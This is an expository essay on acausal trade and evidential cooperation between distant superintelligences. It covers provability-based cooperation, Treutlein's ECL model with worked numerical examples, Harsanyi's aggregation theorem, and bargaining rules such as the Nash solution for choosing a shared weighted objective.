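Agents beyond each other's horizons have no common source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that without one, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. But they also prove a version of the theorem for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's move. Such a game could describe agents that each act only in their own region but want as many paperclips or thumbtacks as possible everywhere.

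### Cooperation by proof

An agent can also reason about another program without running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used provability logic to design agents that cooperate with each other even if their source code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The basic design, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

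Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate, so it would be true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and both cooperate. The usual form of the theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but Critch (2016) proved a version for agents with limited resources.

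James Payor found a lemma that gives a shorter route to cooperation. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains it using the idea of a trustworthy group. Here, a pair of agents is trustworthy if a proof that both will cooperate would guarantee that both do. The argument assumes that each agent follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that we are trustworthy".

1. If both agents cooperate, they are trustworthy, because they do what a proof of cooperation would say they do.

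2. That is a truth of logic. Anyone with a proof that both agents cooperate could therefore extend it into a proof that they are trustworthy.

3. By their rule, the agents cooperate if there is a proof that they are trustworthy. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.

4. That is exactly what it means for them to be trustworthy, so they are.

5. Steps 1 to 4 are themselves a proof that the agents are trustworthy. By their rule, both cooperate.

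Neither agent has to move first, and the argument is finite. It also works for larger groups. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a theorem for three agents and estimates that proofs of this kind are about three times as efficient as those that use Löb's theorem.

Civilisations that settle on different methods could still cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his program with the random stop and a FairBot that uses proofs also form a cooperative equilibrium.

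Cooper and colleagues point out that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or even impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do, whereas one can always run it. Proofs are also poorly suited to an agent that has only probabilities to work with. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to statements about their own reasoning. Payor's lemma may have a probabilistic version that avoids this problem. If it does, agents could use it to cooperate under uncertainty, according to the LessWrong reference page *Payor's Lemma*.

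### Similarity instead of source code

A superintelligence beyond the cosmic horizon can't send anyone its program, but evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require one, because an agent can use its own choice as evidence of what similar reasoners choose. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) describes ECL as the special case of acausal trade in which similarity replaces mutual simulation. He thinks humans might be capable of ECL, while acausal trade in general is probably feasible only for superhuman AI.

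Treutlein nevertheless sees no principled distinction between the two. For an exact copy in an identical room, it is clear what "the same choice" means. It is less clear for a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser, which have different goals and control different galaxies. If the first gives 10 per cent of its galaxy to thumbtacks, that could be evidence that the second will give 10 per cent of its own to paperclips, or that it will give whatever share follows from the same rule, which might be 2 per cent or 40. The paperclip maximiser has to work out how a similar mind would reason in a similar position, while that mind is trying to do the same.

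This brings back the regress. In the textbook version of evidential reasoning, an agent first forms beliefs about what each option would indicate, then picks the best one. Treutlein argues that these two steps can't be cleanly separated here, because an agent's commitment to respond to others in a certain way may affect what it should expect them to do. He therefore models ECL as a bargaining problem, even though nobody bargains. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, saw this difficulty as a reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

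The regress seems less serious for superintelligences, which might find an argument that settles both sides' choices at once, as Payor's lemma does for simple programs. They would still have to estimate which other agents exist and what those agents want.

### What a deal with strangers is worth

Treutlein groups agents into types. Two agents are of the same type if they have the same values and are in the same kind of situation. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility of an agent of type t is

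EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u(t′→t)

Here u(t→t) is the utility that the agent produces for itself in its own region, and n is the number of agents, so there are n − 1 others. For each type t′, p(t′|t) is the probability an agent of type t assigns to any given other agent being of type t′, and u(t′→t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ produces for agents of type t. The sum covers every type, including t itself.

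The formula assumes that utility adds up across regions, as it does for a machine that wants more paperclips in total. It doesn't cover an agent that cares about average happiness in the multiverse, because for that agent the value of what happens in one place depends on what happens elsewhere.

If there are a great many agents, each one's own region hardly matters to its expected utility, so an agent directly loses little by trading a share of that region for benefits from millions of others. But under evidential reasoning, its decision is also evidence about what all the other agents of its own type will do. If it diverts resources to other types, they probably do too, and it loses what they would otherwise have produced for it. A deal is therefore worthwhile only if the agent expects to gain more from other types than it loses from its own, with each type weighted by how common the agent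 believes it to be.

Suppose a universe contains only paperclip maximisers and thumbtack maximisers. Each machine has one unit of resource to divide between the two products, and the utility of each product is the square root of the amount spent on it. Spending everything on one product gives its maximisers a utility of 1, while an even split gives each type about 0.71. Let p be the probability that each type assigns to a distant machine being of the other type.

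Without a deal, every machine makes only its own product. A paperclip maximiser then gets 1 from each distant machine of its own type and nothing from the rest, an average of 1 − p. Under a symmetric deal, every machine gives a share y to the other type's product, and the average becomes (1 − p)√(1 − y) + p√y. The best share is y = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which raises the average to √(p² + (1 − p)²).

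| Belief p that a distant agent is of the other type | Share given to the other type | Average without a deal | Average with the best deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.707 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.750 | 0.791 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.6% |

These gains match Treutlein's formula for the same case. He considers only values of p up to one half, because he finds it more plausible that agents think their own type is more common than others. A superintelligence has at least one example of a mind with its own values, namely itself, and may have no other examples.

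The table also bears on whether superintelligences would act as if they had one goal. At p = 0.5, paperclip and thumbtack maximisers make the same mixture of the two products, so an observer couldn't tell from a galaxy's contents which type controlled it. At p = 0.25, each type still devotes 90 per cent of its resources to its own product. The 2012 LessWrong version of the argument, in which each AI bargains away most of its influence over its own region, therefore holds only if the AIs don't take their own existence as strong evidence about what others want.

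Doubts about how others reason have a similar effect. Treutlein divides each type into agents whose choices are linked in the required way and agents whose choices are independent. If the linked agents make up the same fraction of every type, the fraction doesn't matter in a large universe, because it reduces the gains and the losses equally. But a paperclip maximiser might be sure that other paperclip maximisers reason as it does, and think there is only a one in three chance that thumbtack maximisers do. Even if it thinks the two types are equally common, it will then expect three quarters of the linked agents to be paperclip maximisers. If the thumbtack maximisers hold the reverse beliefs, the gain drops from 41 per cent to 5 per cent.

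### The double decrease

When p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the gain falls much faster than p, to about one sixty-seventh of its original size. Treutlein credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who called it the "double decrease". If a partner is less likely to exist, the agent expects less in return and so offers less. The partner reasons the same way and offers less too.

Suppose that each of two agents can raise the other's utility by x by giving up x²/2 of its own, so each further increase requires a larger sacrifice. If both agents are certain to exist, the best symmetric deal is for each to raise the other's utility by 1. Each gives up 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2. Now suppose that each agent exists but thinks the other has only an even chance of existing. The best deal is then for each to raise the other's utility by 1/2, giving up 1/8. Each can expect to receive half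 of 1/2, which is 1/4, so its expected net gain is 1/8. Halving the probability therefore reduces the gain to a quarter of what it was.

Agents could avoid this double decrease by honouring the deal they would have made before any of them existed. In a 2017 post from his series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong works through this case and finds no double decrease. Each existing agent in his example would still raise the other's utility by 1, so halving the probability would only halve the gain each expected beforehand. The double decrease returns if agents consider only what they can gain now that they exist. It gets worse if some refuse any deal that doesn't leave them better off than no trade, because this shrinks the network for everyone else.

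The size of the effect also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With square-root returns and a small p, an agent gives away roughly p² of its resources. If utility is the logarithm of the amount spent, the best share is p itself, so an agent with p = 0.1 still devotes a tenth of its resources to its partners.

Such generosity sacrifices little utility if resources are plentiful. If a machine with a billion units has logarithmic utility, giving away half of them lowers the utility it gets from its own resources by only about 3 per cent. In Treutlein's model, the gain from trade for machines of this size is 93 per cent at p = 0.5, 30 per cent at p = 0.25 and 9 per cent at p = 0.1. With only 100 units each, the gains are 70, 17 and 3 per cent. He relates the logarithmic case to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which making a deal at all matters far more to each party than getting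 a larger share of it.

A machine that values only the number of paperclips has no diminishing returns. If every region is equally suited to both products, such machines can't gain from a symmetric deal when p is below one half. They can still trade if each is better placed to make what the other wants, as in the 2009 example where an agent could produce 10 units for itself or 16 for its partner. A full exchange replaces 10(1 − p) with 16p, which is better only if p exceeds 10/26, or about 0.38. Below that level, this trade stops entirely rather than shrinking gradually.

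### Too many possible partners

A model with two types may leave out the hardest part of the problem. Sceptics object that stories about acausal trade usually feature two agents that have singled each other out, though neither would have a description of the other. An agent could know only what it can deduce about its partners from a general theory of the universe. There are far more possible minds than atoms in the visible universe, so even a superintelligence couldn't model them one by one. And for any partner that would reward a certain act, one can imagine another that would punish it. Pascal's wager faces the same difficulty, because it recommends belief in God for the sake of an infinite reward but ignores other gods who might reward or punish different beliefs.

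Defenders can reply that an agent doesn't need to identify particular partners. Treutlein's formula uses only the probabilities of types, so an agent can trade with the whole distribution at once. A type that is unlikely to exist can still matter if it would have many members. Suppose a goal has one chance in a thousand of existing anywhere, but would have a million adherents if it did. For an agent whose utility adds up across regions, this is equivalent to a thousand certain adherents. Some writers would replace separate bargains with general norms, which would require even less knowledge of any particular partner.

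When the square-root example is extended to many types, the gains from trade depend on how common each agent believes its own type to be, not just on the number of types. If there are 100 types and every agent believes them all equally common, each agent gives its own goal 1 per cent of its resources and ends up with ten times as much utility as without trade. If each agent instead believes that half of all distant agents share its values, and spreads the other half evenly over 100 other types, it gives away only about 1 per cent of its resources and gains 0.5 per cent in utility. Dividing the other agents into more types therefore greatly reduces the gains from trade if agents give special weight to their own type, but doesn't reduce them otherwise.

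Logarithmic returns again make a large difference. With the second set of beliefs and a billion units each, the gain is still 71 per cent. Even with a million other types, the gain would be 27 per cent, although each type would then get only 500 units from each machine of another type.

These figures leave out the resources needed to work out the distribution, and they assume that no goals are directly opposed. If some agents want more paperclips and equally many want fewer, an agent can't satisfy both groups, and their demands may cancel out. The demands are less likely to cancel exactly if one goal is more common than its opposite or if the agents who hold it have more resources. The reply to the many-gods objection therefore depends on whether a superintelligence could discover such differences by reasoning alone.

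An agent also needs its partners to predict that it exists. A very unusual superintelligence might correctly predict that thumbtack maximisers are common, but also that they consider minds like its own too rare to be worth trading with. It would then have little to gain by making thumbtacks. According to Treutlein, an agent that others think rare is in the same position as one that has little to offer.

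Treutlein's model also assumes that all agents start with the same prior probabilities and differ only because each has learned its own type. He warns that if their priors differ, gains could shrink further or the analysis could fail completely. The model does not cover a universe in which almost every agent has unique values, so that there are about as many types as agents. An agent would then have so few distant counterparts of its own type that it could no longer ignore its own region, and giving up part of that region would again be a noticeable loss.

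## Why an efficient deal gives everyone the same objective

A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser could agree to many kinds of deal, such as a fixed share of each galaxy or a list of favours. According to the fifth premise, if the deal wastes nothing, both will act to maximise the same weighted sum of their two utility functions. This premise has firmer support than the others because it follows from theorems in economics and bargaining theory, but some superintelligences would not meet the theorems' conditions.

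### Why a weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an observer who ranks options on behalf of a group. Suppose the observer and all the members maximise expected utility, and the observer likes one option at least as much as another whenever every member does. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem then implies that the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices. Oesterheld notes that the 1955 proof contained an error, but others have since published correct proofs.

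Without a weighted sum, an observer can choose an option that everyone affected likes less than another. Suppose the observer scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off, and can either give two people 4 each or toss a coin and give 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Both people prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each of them in expectation. But the toss always leaves one of them with 0, so the observer scores it at 0 and gives them 4 each instead. For this reason, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about building an AI to serve everyone, warns against adding a separate term for equality to the AI's goals.

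Geometry explains this more generally. Each available policy can be plotted as a point, with one person's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. A weighted coin toss between two policies can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the region of achievable points has no dents. Therefore, through any point on its upper right edge, where neither person can gain unless the other loses, we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of this line gives a pair of weights, and no achievable point has a higher weighted sum of the two expected utilities than the point on the edge.

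*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) reports that the economist Amartya Sen and others objected when Harsanyi used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism. Sen thought it showed only how to represent preferences with numbers, and so had little ethical significance. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the ethical reading in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start from an independent utilitarian ranking, based on the sum of people's utilities, and show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must follow a weighted version of it. Superintelligences that only want an efficient deal can ignore this dispute. It matters more for Alexander's claim that their shared objective is the moral law, since the theorem applies to paperclip maximisers as well as to people.

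Harsanyi's theorem does not establish convergence, because it applies to one observer at a time and does not specify the weights. An agent could satisfy it by giving all the weight to its own utility function. Superintelligences could therefore each maximise a different weighted sum.

### Alice and Bob

Treutlein closes this gap with a second theorem, which he introduces with an example derived from one of Armstrong's. Alice and Bob live in separate places, and each cares about what both of them do. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount the two of them spend on her. Bob's utility is √(2a) + √(2b), where a is what Alice spends on him and b is what he spends on himself. Either of them has to spend x²/2 to produce x units of utility for Bob, so each additional unit of utility takes more of the resource than the last.

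Without trade, each spends everything on themselves. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

Now suppose that each maximises Alice's utility plus w times Bob's. Each will keep helping Bob until giving him a little more utility would reduce Alice's by w times as much. At that point, each has reduced Alice's utility by w²/2 and increased Bob's by w.

| | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on Bob | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
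|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Alice uses w = 1, Bob uses w = 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Both use w = 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

With weights of 1 and 3, Alice and Bob use 5 units to give Bob a utility of 4. With a shared weight of 2, they need only 4 units, which leaves one more for Alice.

The waste comes from a difference in exchange rates. When Alice uses a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 3, Alice gives up about 1 unit of her own utility for each extra unit she produces for Bob, while Bob can produce about 3 more units for Alice for each unit he stops producing for himself. If Alice raises her contribution to Bob's utility from 1 to 1.1, she gives up 0.105. If Bob lowers his from 3 to 2.9, he can produce 0.295 more for Alice. Bob's utility stays the same and Alice's rises by 0.19. They could also share the gain by having Bob keep some of what he freed. They can keep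 making such shifts until their rates are equal.

Treutlein proves the result for any finite number of agents, each maximising some weighted sum of everyone's utilities in its own region. If they all use the same positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped one agent without hurting any other would raise a sum that is already at its maximum. If two agents use different weights, and the trade-offs available in each region vary smoothly, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, because those two could both gain by changing what they do in their regions.

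The theorem does not determine the weights. Any shared w between about 1.58 and 2.24 leaves both Alice and Bob at least as well off as without trade, so they need a further principle to choose one.

### One objective, different actions

How an agent serves the shared objective depends on what its region is suited to producing. Suppose again that a unit of material can become either 10 paperclips or 16 thumbtacks in the paperclip maximiser's galaxy, and either 10 thumbtacks or 16 paperclips in the thumbtack maximiser's. If both machines value a paperclip and a thumbtack equally, the paperclip maximiser will make only thumbtacks and the thumbtack maximiser only paperclips. If each galaxy were better suited to its owner's product, each machine would serve the same objective by making only what it originally wanted.

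Ordinary trade has the same property. One reply to the 2012 LessWrong version of the argument cited the Coase theorem, roughly that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome. The reply pointed out that perfect bargaining would therefore lead them to maximise a single welfare function, with weights that depend on what each person brought to the bargain. But this doesn't mean buyers and sellers come to want the same things.

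The two galaxies also show that agents can sometimes use different weights without wasting anything. The paperclip maximiser will make thumbtacks as long as it counts each one as more than 10/16, or 0.625, of a paperclip. The thumbtack maximiser will make paperclips as long as it counts a thumbtack as less than 1.6 paperclips. If the first counts a thumbtack as 0.7 paperclips and the second counts it as 1.5, each favours its own product, yet they still make the full exchange. Treutlein's theorem allows this because the trade-offs here have a sharp corner instead of changing smoothly.

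Such tolerance would probably shrink as the agents' opportunities became more varied. Oesterheld considers two agents who can each take some utility or give the other slightly more. If each can take 10 or give 11, and each counts its own utility 20 per cent more than the other's, both will take 10 when both could have had 11. A galaxy would offer a huge number of such choices at slightly different rates of exchange, so almost any bias would waste some utility. Oesterheld was moderately confident that biased weights are always inefficient but had no formal proof. Treutlein's theorem proves this for smooth trade-offs, but the case of the two galaxies is an exception.

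### When several plans tie

Even if everyone knows the right weights, the weighted sum may not determine what each of them should do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players can send one another cake but cannot communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Player 1 has one cake of each flavour, player 2 has three vanilla cakes, and player 3 has one strawberry cake. A cake of their less preferred flavour is worth 1 to players 1 and 2, and any cake is worth 1 to player 3, so the three start with utilities of 3, 3 and 1.

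They would all gain if player 1 ended up with three vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry cake, and player 3 with one of each, giving them utilities of 6, 4 and 2. This division is efficient, and it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities only if the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 4. With those weights, a vanilla cake adds 4 to the sum whether it goes to player 1 or player 3, and a strawberry cake adds 4 whether it goes to player 2 or player 3. The sum is therefore 24 both for the efficient division and for a division that gives player 3 all six cakes. A player who knows only the shared objective can't tell which of these plans the others are following.

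This happens because the edge of the achievable region has a flat stretch, where a range of divisions gives the same sum. Dai's example of paperclips and staples has the same problem. In the discussion of the forum post on Harsanyi's theorem, one participant proposed that the agents toss a coin and then build an expected utility maximiser according to the result. Another replied that the agents would then have chosen the fair outcome themselves, and the machine they built would not represent their joint preferences. Diminishing returns, like those in Bob's utility function, remove the ties by curving the edge.

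### Giving up influence over one's own region

Another objection in the 2012 discussion was that an AI would be foolish to bargain away its own region for a small amount of influence over everything else, whether or not the trade was acausal. The objector thought it would make more sense to trade away influence over faraway places, since the AIs there presumably care about them more.

Agents that can never meet can influence faraway places only through trade, so their own regions are all they can offer. But a weighted sum of their utilities already takes account of where each agent cares most. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each have one unit of resource. Each machine's utility from a region is the square root of the amount spent there on its product, but it gives its own region three times as much weight as the other. If both maximise the plain sum of their utilities,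 they share an objective, but each still spends 90 per cent of its region on its own product and only 10 per cent on the other's. Each machine's utility rises from 3 without trade to about 3.16.

The result changes when there are a million machines of each kind. A paperclip in any region then matters to a million paperclip maximisers, and the owner's extra concern for its own region hardly affects the total. Maximising the shared objective therefore means an almost even split everywhere. Each paperclip maximiser still benefits from the deal, because it loses less than 1 unit of utility at home and gains more than 400,000 from other regions.

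The objection therefore holds for agents that care more about their own region than about all other regions combined. If each of the two million machines gives its own region a weight of 3 and all other regions combined a weight of 1, each gives up only about 2 per cent of its region. Contrary to the conclusion of the 2012 argument, such machines could share a single objective without giving up most of their local influence.

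### Values that do not add up

Treutlein's theorem, like his formula for expected utility, assumes that each utility function is a sum of separate contributions from each region, a property called additive separability. Oesterheld shows that if all the utility functions have this form, so does the compromise utility function. Each agent can then maximise the part that concerns its own region without considering what the others do. In the example with a shared weight of 2, Alice should spend 2 units on Bob whatever he does.

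Some values are not additively separable. An agent might want someone to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, but not care about a second proof. Whether working on a proof is useful then depends on whether others are working on one. If all the agents reason alike, they may all write the same proof or all leave it to someone else. A shared objective doesn't solve this problem, and the agents might have to randomise, like Hofstadter's twenty players. Oesterheld suggests that concern for biodiversity may also violate additive separability, and Treutlein mentions goods with diminishing returns across the whole multiverse.

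Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who exists, isn't additive either. But Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this matters less when the agent's choices leave a large enough background population unaffected. Suppose a very large number of people, N, exist with an average welfare of 5. Adding someone with a welfare of 7 raises the average by about 2/N, and adding someone with a welfare of 4 lowers it by about 1/N. Maximising the average is then almost the same as maximising the sum of each new person's welfare minus 5, which is an additive goal.

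This may not help an agent that cooperates for evidential reasons. If the similar agents whose choices it takes into account control the welfare of much of the population, the remaining background may be too small for the approximation to hold.

Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks that a universe large enough for this kind of cooperation is most likely infinite. With infinitely many galaxies, one paperclip per galaxy and two paperclips per galaxy both add up to infinity, so their totals can't rank them. He finds it plausible that a solution to this general problem in ethics would leave his conclusions intact. He is more concerned that there may be a continuum of value systems. Dividing the continuum into a finite number of types might work, but the continuous case could also bring entirely new problems.

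Harsanyi's theorem also requires every agent to be able to rank any two options. But an agent might have no settled view about how much art is worth a given amount of suffering. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to such agents by representing each agent's preferences with a set of utility functions. A set of weighted sums then replaces the single sum, and if those sums rank two options differently, the shared objective may not rank them at all.

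### Agents with different beliefs

In Treutlein's theorem, the agents know who the others are and what they can do. When agents disagree about the facts, a fixed weighted sum can be inefficient. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two parties who know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and build a machine to act for both of them. Critch proved that an efficient machine must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. As it learns about the world, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party had assigned to what the machine observed.

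In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The first owner is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the second is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to the first owner when it sees red and to the second when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

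If the owners start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the first owner the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. If the first owner's weight is between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same owner. At the two boundary values, two divisions score equally, but Critch shows that the robot still can't give both owners an expected 27.

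The arrangement is a bet on the colour. One owner will get nothing, but each expects it to be the other. If the owners had the same beliefs, they would assign the same probability to every observation. Their relative weights would then never change, and the robot would maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Critch points out that the robot behaves as if facts and values were connected, so that whichever owner is right about the world also has the correct goals. As evidence favours one owner's beliefs, the robot gives more weight to that owner's goals. Critch suggests that a person who reasoned this way might experience the change as discovering the answer to a moral question.

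Distant superintelligences may disagree in a similar way about which goals are common. Suppose each type of machine thinks any given distant machine has a 75 per cent chance of sharing its goal. Paperclip maximisers then assign a probability of 0.75 to a paperclip maximiser controlling a given distant galaxy, while thumbtack maximisers assign 0.25. If the two types start with equal weights, Critch's rule gives paperclips three times the weight of thumbtacks in galaxies that paperclip maximisers control, and the reverse in galaxies that thumbtack maximisers control. With square-root returns, each machine gives 10 per cent of its galaxy to the other product, which is also the best symmetric deal in Treutlein's model when p is 0.25.

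Both types would therefore follow the same efficient rule but maximise different weighted sums. To maximise the same sum everywhere, they would need to agree on how common each type is, for instance by judging the deal as an agent would before learning its own goal.

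## Which deal: weights, threats and breakaway groups

Alice and Bob waste nothing if they both put the same weight w on Bob's utility, but both gain only if w is between about 1.58 and 2.24. With a shared weight, Alice gets 15 − w² and Bob gets 2w. A weight of 1 is as efficient as any other, but it would give Bob only 2, less than the 3.16 he gets alone. Between the two limits, raising w gives Bob more and Alice less. Alice gets all the gain at the lower limit, where she ends up with 12.5, and Bob gets all of it at the upper limit, where he ends up with 4.47.

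If Alice and Bob could talk, they could negotiate w. Superintelligences that can never meet would have to arrive at the same weights separately. Each would also have to prefer the resulting deal to staying out or joining a smaller group.

### Putting utilities on a common scale

Oesterheld proposed that agents normalise their utility functions, which means putting them on a common scale, and then add them. The simplest method is range normalisation, which sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. If Alice and Bob spent everything on Alice, she would get 15, and if they spent everything on Bob, he would get 7.63. Adding their normalised utilities therefore amounts to giving Bob's utility a weight of 15/7.63, or 1.96, relative to Alice's. This leaves both better off than they would be without a deal.

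Range normalisation works here only because Alice's and Bob's resources are not too unequal. Suppose Alice has 14 units and Bob has 1. Without a deal, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 1.41, and any shared weight between 0.71 and 1 would benefit both. But range normalisation gives a weight of 2.24. Alice then spends 2.5 units on Bob, Bob spends his unit on himself, and Alice is left with 11.5, less than the 14 she would get without a deal. Oesterheld makes the same objection with a millionaire and a beggar. He adds that range normalisation can be unfair even between equally powerful agents. If one of them cares mainly about something that is almost never attainable, the normalised sum will nearly always favour the other.

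He thought variance normalisation was more promising. It rescales the utility functions so that they all vary equally across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt has shown that, under certain assumptions, only this method gives every agent the same voting power.

Treutlein objects that variance normalisation can also leave an agent worse off than no deal. In his example, two players each get 0 if they look after themselves. The first player can give up 1 to raise the second player's utility by 3. The second player's only alternative lowers the first player's utility by 3 and the second player's own by 1. If all four combinations of actions count equally, the two utility functions have the same variance, so the method adds them unchanged. The sum is highest when only the first player makes the sacrifice, which leaves that player with −1 and the second with 3. The example is extreme,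 because no deal could have helped the first player, but it shows that equal voting power doesn't guarantee that everyone has a reason to take part.

Oesterheld's own criterion was that everyone should gain equally from the compromise. In the original Alice and Bob example, this gives Bob a weight of 2.03 and each of them a gain of 0.89. The result still depends on the scale. If Bob's utilities were all multiplied by ten, then in the original units his weight would be only 1.69 and Alice would gain ten times as much as he does. But both would still gain, so a badly chosen scale does less harm than under simple addition. Oesterheld left the details open, including whether agents who contribute more resources should gain more.

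### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to choose a deal directly and work out the weights afterwards. His main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. Alice and Bob would maximise (5 − w²)(2w − 3.16). The best weight is about 1.92, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the best deal unchanged, so the agents don't need a common scale.

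The mathematician John Nash proposed this solution in 1950. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It is Pareto optimal.
- Rescaling anyone's utility function doesn't change the deal.
- Relabelling the parties doesn't change what each of them gets.
- Removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the deal.

The last condition has an equivalent that is useful for large groups. If some parties keep what the deal gives them while the rest renegotiate under the Nash solution, the rest will choose the same deal again.

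Without the third condition, a rule may raise each party's gain to a different power before multiplying. For example, squaring Alice's gain because she has twice Bob's resources lowers the weight on Bob to 1.82. Other powers can produce any weight between 1.58 and 2.24, so the remaining conditions barely narrow the choice. Treutlein accepts that fairness should probably take account of what each party contributes, which the third condition ignores.

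The best-known alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. For Alice and Bob, this fraction is about 19 per cent.

| Rule | Weight on Bob | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Range normalisation | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.01 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
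| Equal gains | 2.03 | 10.89 | 4.05 |

Treutlein thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mishandles agents with the same values. Suppose three agents divide a surplus of 1, and two of them share a goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared goal and half to the third agent's goal. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, as if each agent had received a third. The two rules would recommend very different deals in a universe with a million paperclip maximisers and one thumbtack maximiser.

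### Would everyone find the same rule?

Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that parties who cannot communicate pick because each expects the others to pick it. The Nash solution is simple to state and follows from plausible conditions. In a model of ordinary haggling, where two parties take turns making offers and talks may break down after each one, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the risk of breakdown approaches zero. Small errors in describing the situation change the deal only slightly. Treutlein also found that searches for papers on the Nash solution returned more than ten times as many results as searches for its rival.

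The number of papers is weak evidence about other civilisations because humans wrote all of them. Treutlein also concedes that Nash's fame and the solution's early publication may explain part of the difference. His stronger point is that any civilisation studying bargaining would probably discover such a simple rule early, but he describes this as a judgment of psychological plausibility that no equilibrium analysis supports.

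An agent's own position can also bias its view of which rule is obvious. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to reduce suffering, calls one form of this bias "superrationalizing". An agent with popular values might simply do whatever benefits most value systems and assume that everyone else will reason just as crudely. An agent with rare values might instead take great care that no minority loses out. Each believes its rule is neutral, but each has been influenced by its own position, which the other doesn't share.

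Small differences between rules may not matter much. If Alice uses the Nash weight and Bob uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky weight, Alice gets 11.13 and Bob gets 3.93. A single shared weight that gave Bob the same utility would give Alice only 0.002 more. Even if each used the acceptable weight that most favours themselves (1.58 for Alice and 2.24 for Bob), they would get 11.25 and 3.82, close to the Nash solution.

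In this example, the waste equals a quarter of the square of the difference between the two weights. Halving the difference removes three quarters of the waste, so agents can get most of the benefits of a deal without agreeing exactly. The closer their weights become, the less they would gain by making them identical, so efficiency alone might leave superintelligences with many similar utility functions instead of one.

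### Rationality allows many deals

Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium to find out which deals are rational. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each action taken is best given what it implies about the others' actions. A Nash equilibrium doesn't account for these implications, so if values add up across regions, the only Nash equilibrium is for all agents to serve their own goals.

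Suppose Alice and Bob each think there is a 99 per cent chance that both will use a weight of 1.7, and a 1 per cent chance that both will spend everything on themselves. They treat any other choice as a sign that the other person will be selfish. If Alice uses 1.7, she can infer that Bob will too, and expects 12.11. If she is selfish, she can infer that Bob will be as well, and expects 10. Bob expects 3.4 from using 1.7 and 3.16 from being selfish. Both therefore use 1.7, as they expected. The formal definition lets the 1 per cent shrink towards zero. It can't start at zero, because an agent that is certain it won't do something can't calculate what doing it would imply.

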